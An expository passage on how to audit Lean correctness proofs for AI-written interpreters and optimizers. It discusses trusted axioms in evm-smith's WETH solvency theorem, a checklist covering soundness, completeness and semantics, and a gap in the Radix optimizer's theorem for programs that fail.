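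*evm-smith*, a project for writing Ethereum contracts without a compiler, publishes a list of what its readers have to trust. Its main theorem concerns the solvency of WETH, a contract that holds Ether and issues tokens in exchange. The list includes Lean's type checker, Nethermind's model of the Ethereum machine, two axioms and five assumptions about the contract. One axiom states that a newly created contract never gets the same address as WETH. Nobody is known to be able to produce the hash collision that would violate this axiom, so it is safe in practice but not mathematically certain. The other axiom should be provable by checking cases, and a cautious reader might ask for that proof. Any AI-written interpreter with a correctness proof should come with a similar list.

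For such an interpreter, the reader should start with the theorem and check:

- which results it compares, and whether they include errors, final memory and printed output
- which programs it covers, and whether ordinary programs meet its conditions
- whether it includes completeness as well as soundness
- which axioms and holes it depends on, which Lean lists with the command `#print axioms`
- whether the semantics is the official one, an edited copy or the model's own

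Radix's optimizer has a theorem that if the original program gives a result, the optimized one gives the same result. The theorem doesn't cover programs that fail. As de Moura points out, replacing `e * 0` with `0` would be wrong, because `e` might fail, for instance by reading outside an array, and the optimized program would carry on with 0 when it should fail too. Radix's agents avoided this mistake, but another optimizer could make it and still satisfy the same theorem.

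A quick way to find such gaps is the CPython reviewers' method of checking whether a statement also holds for a broken version of the code. If the statement holds for `refuse`, it is missing completeness. If it holds for an interpreter that swaps the operands of `div`, something is wrong with the conditions or the semantics, however long the proof is.
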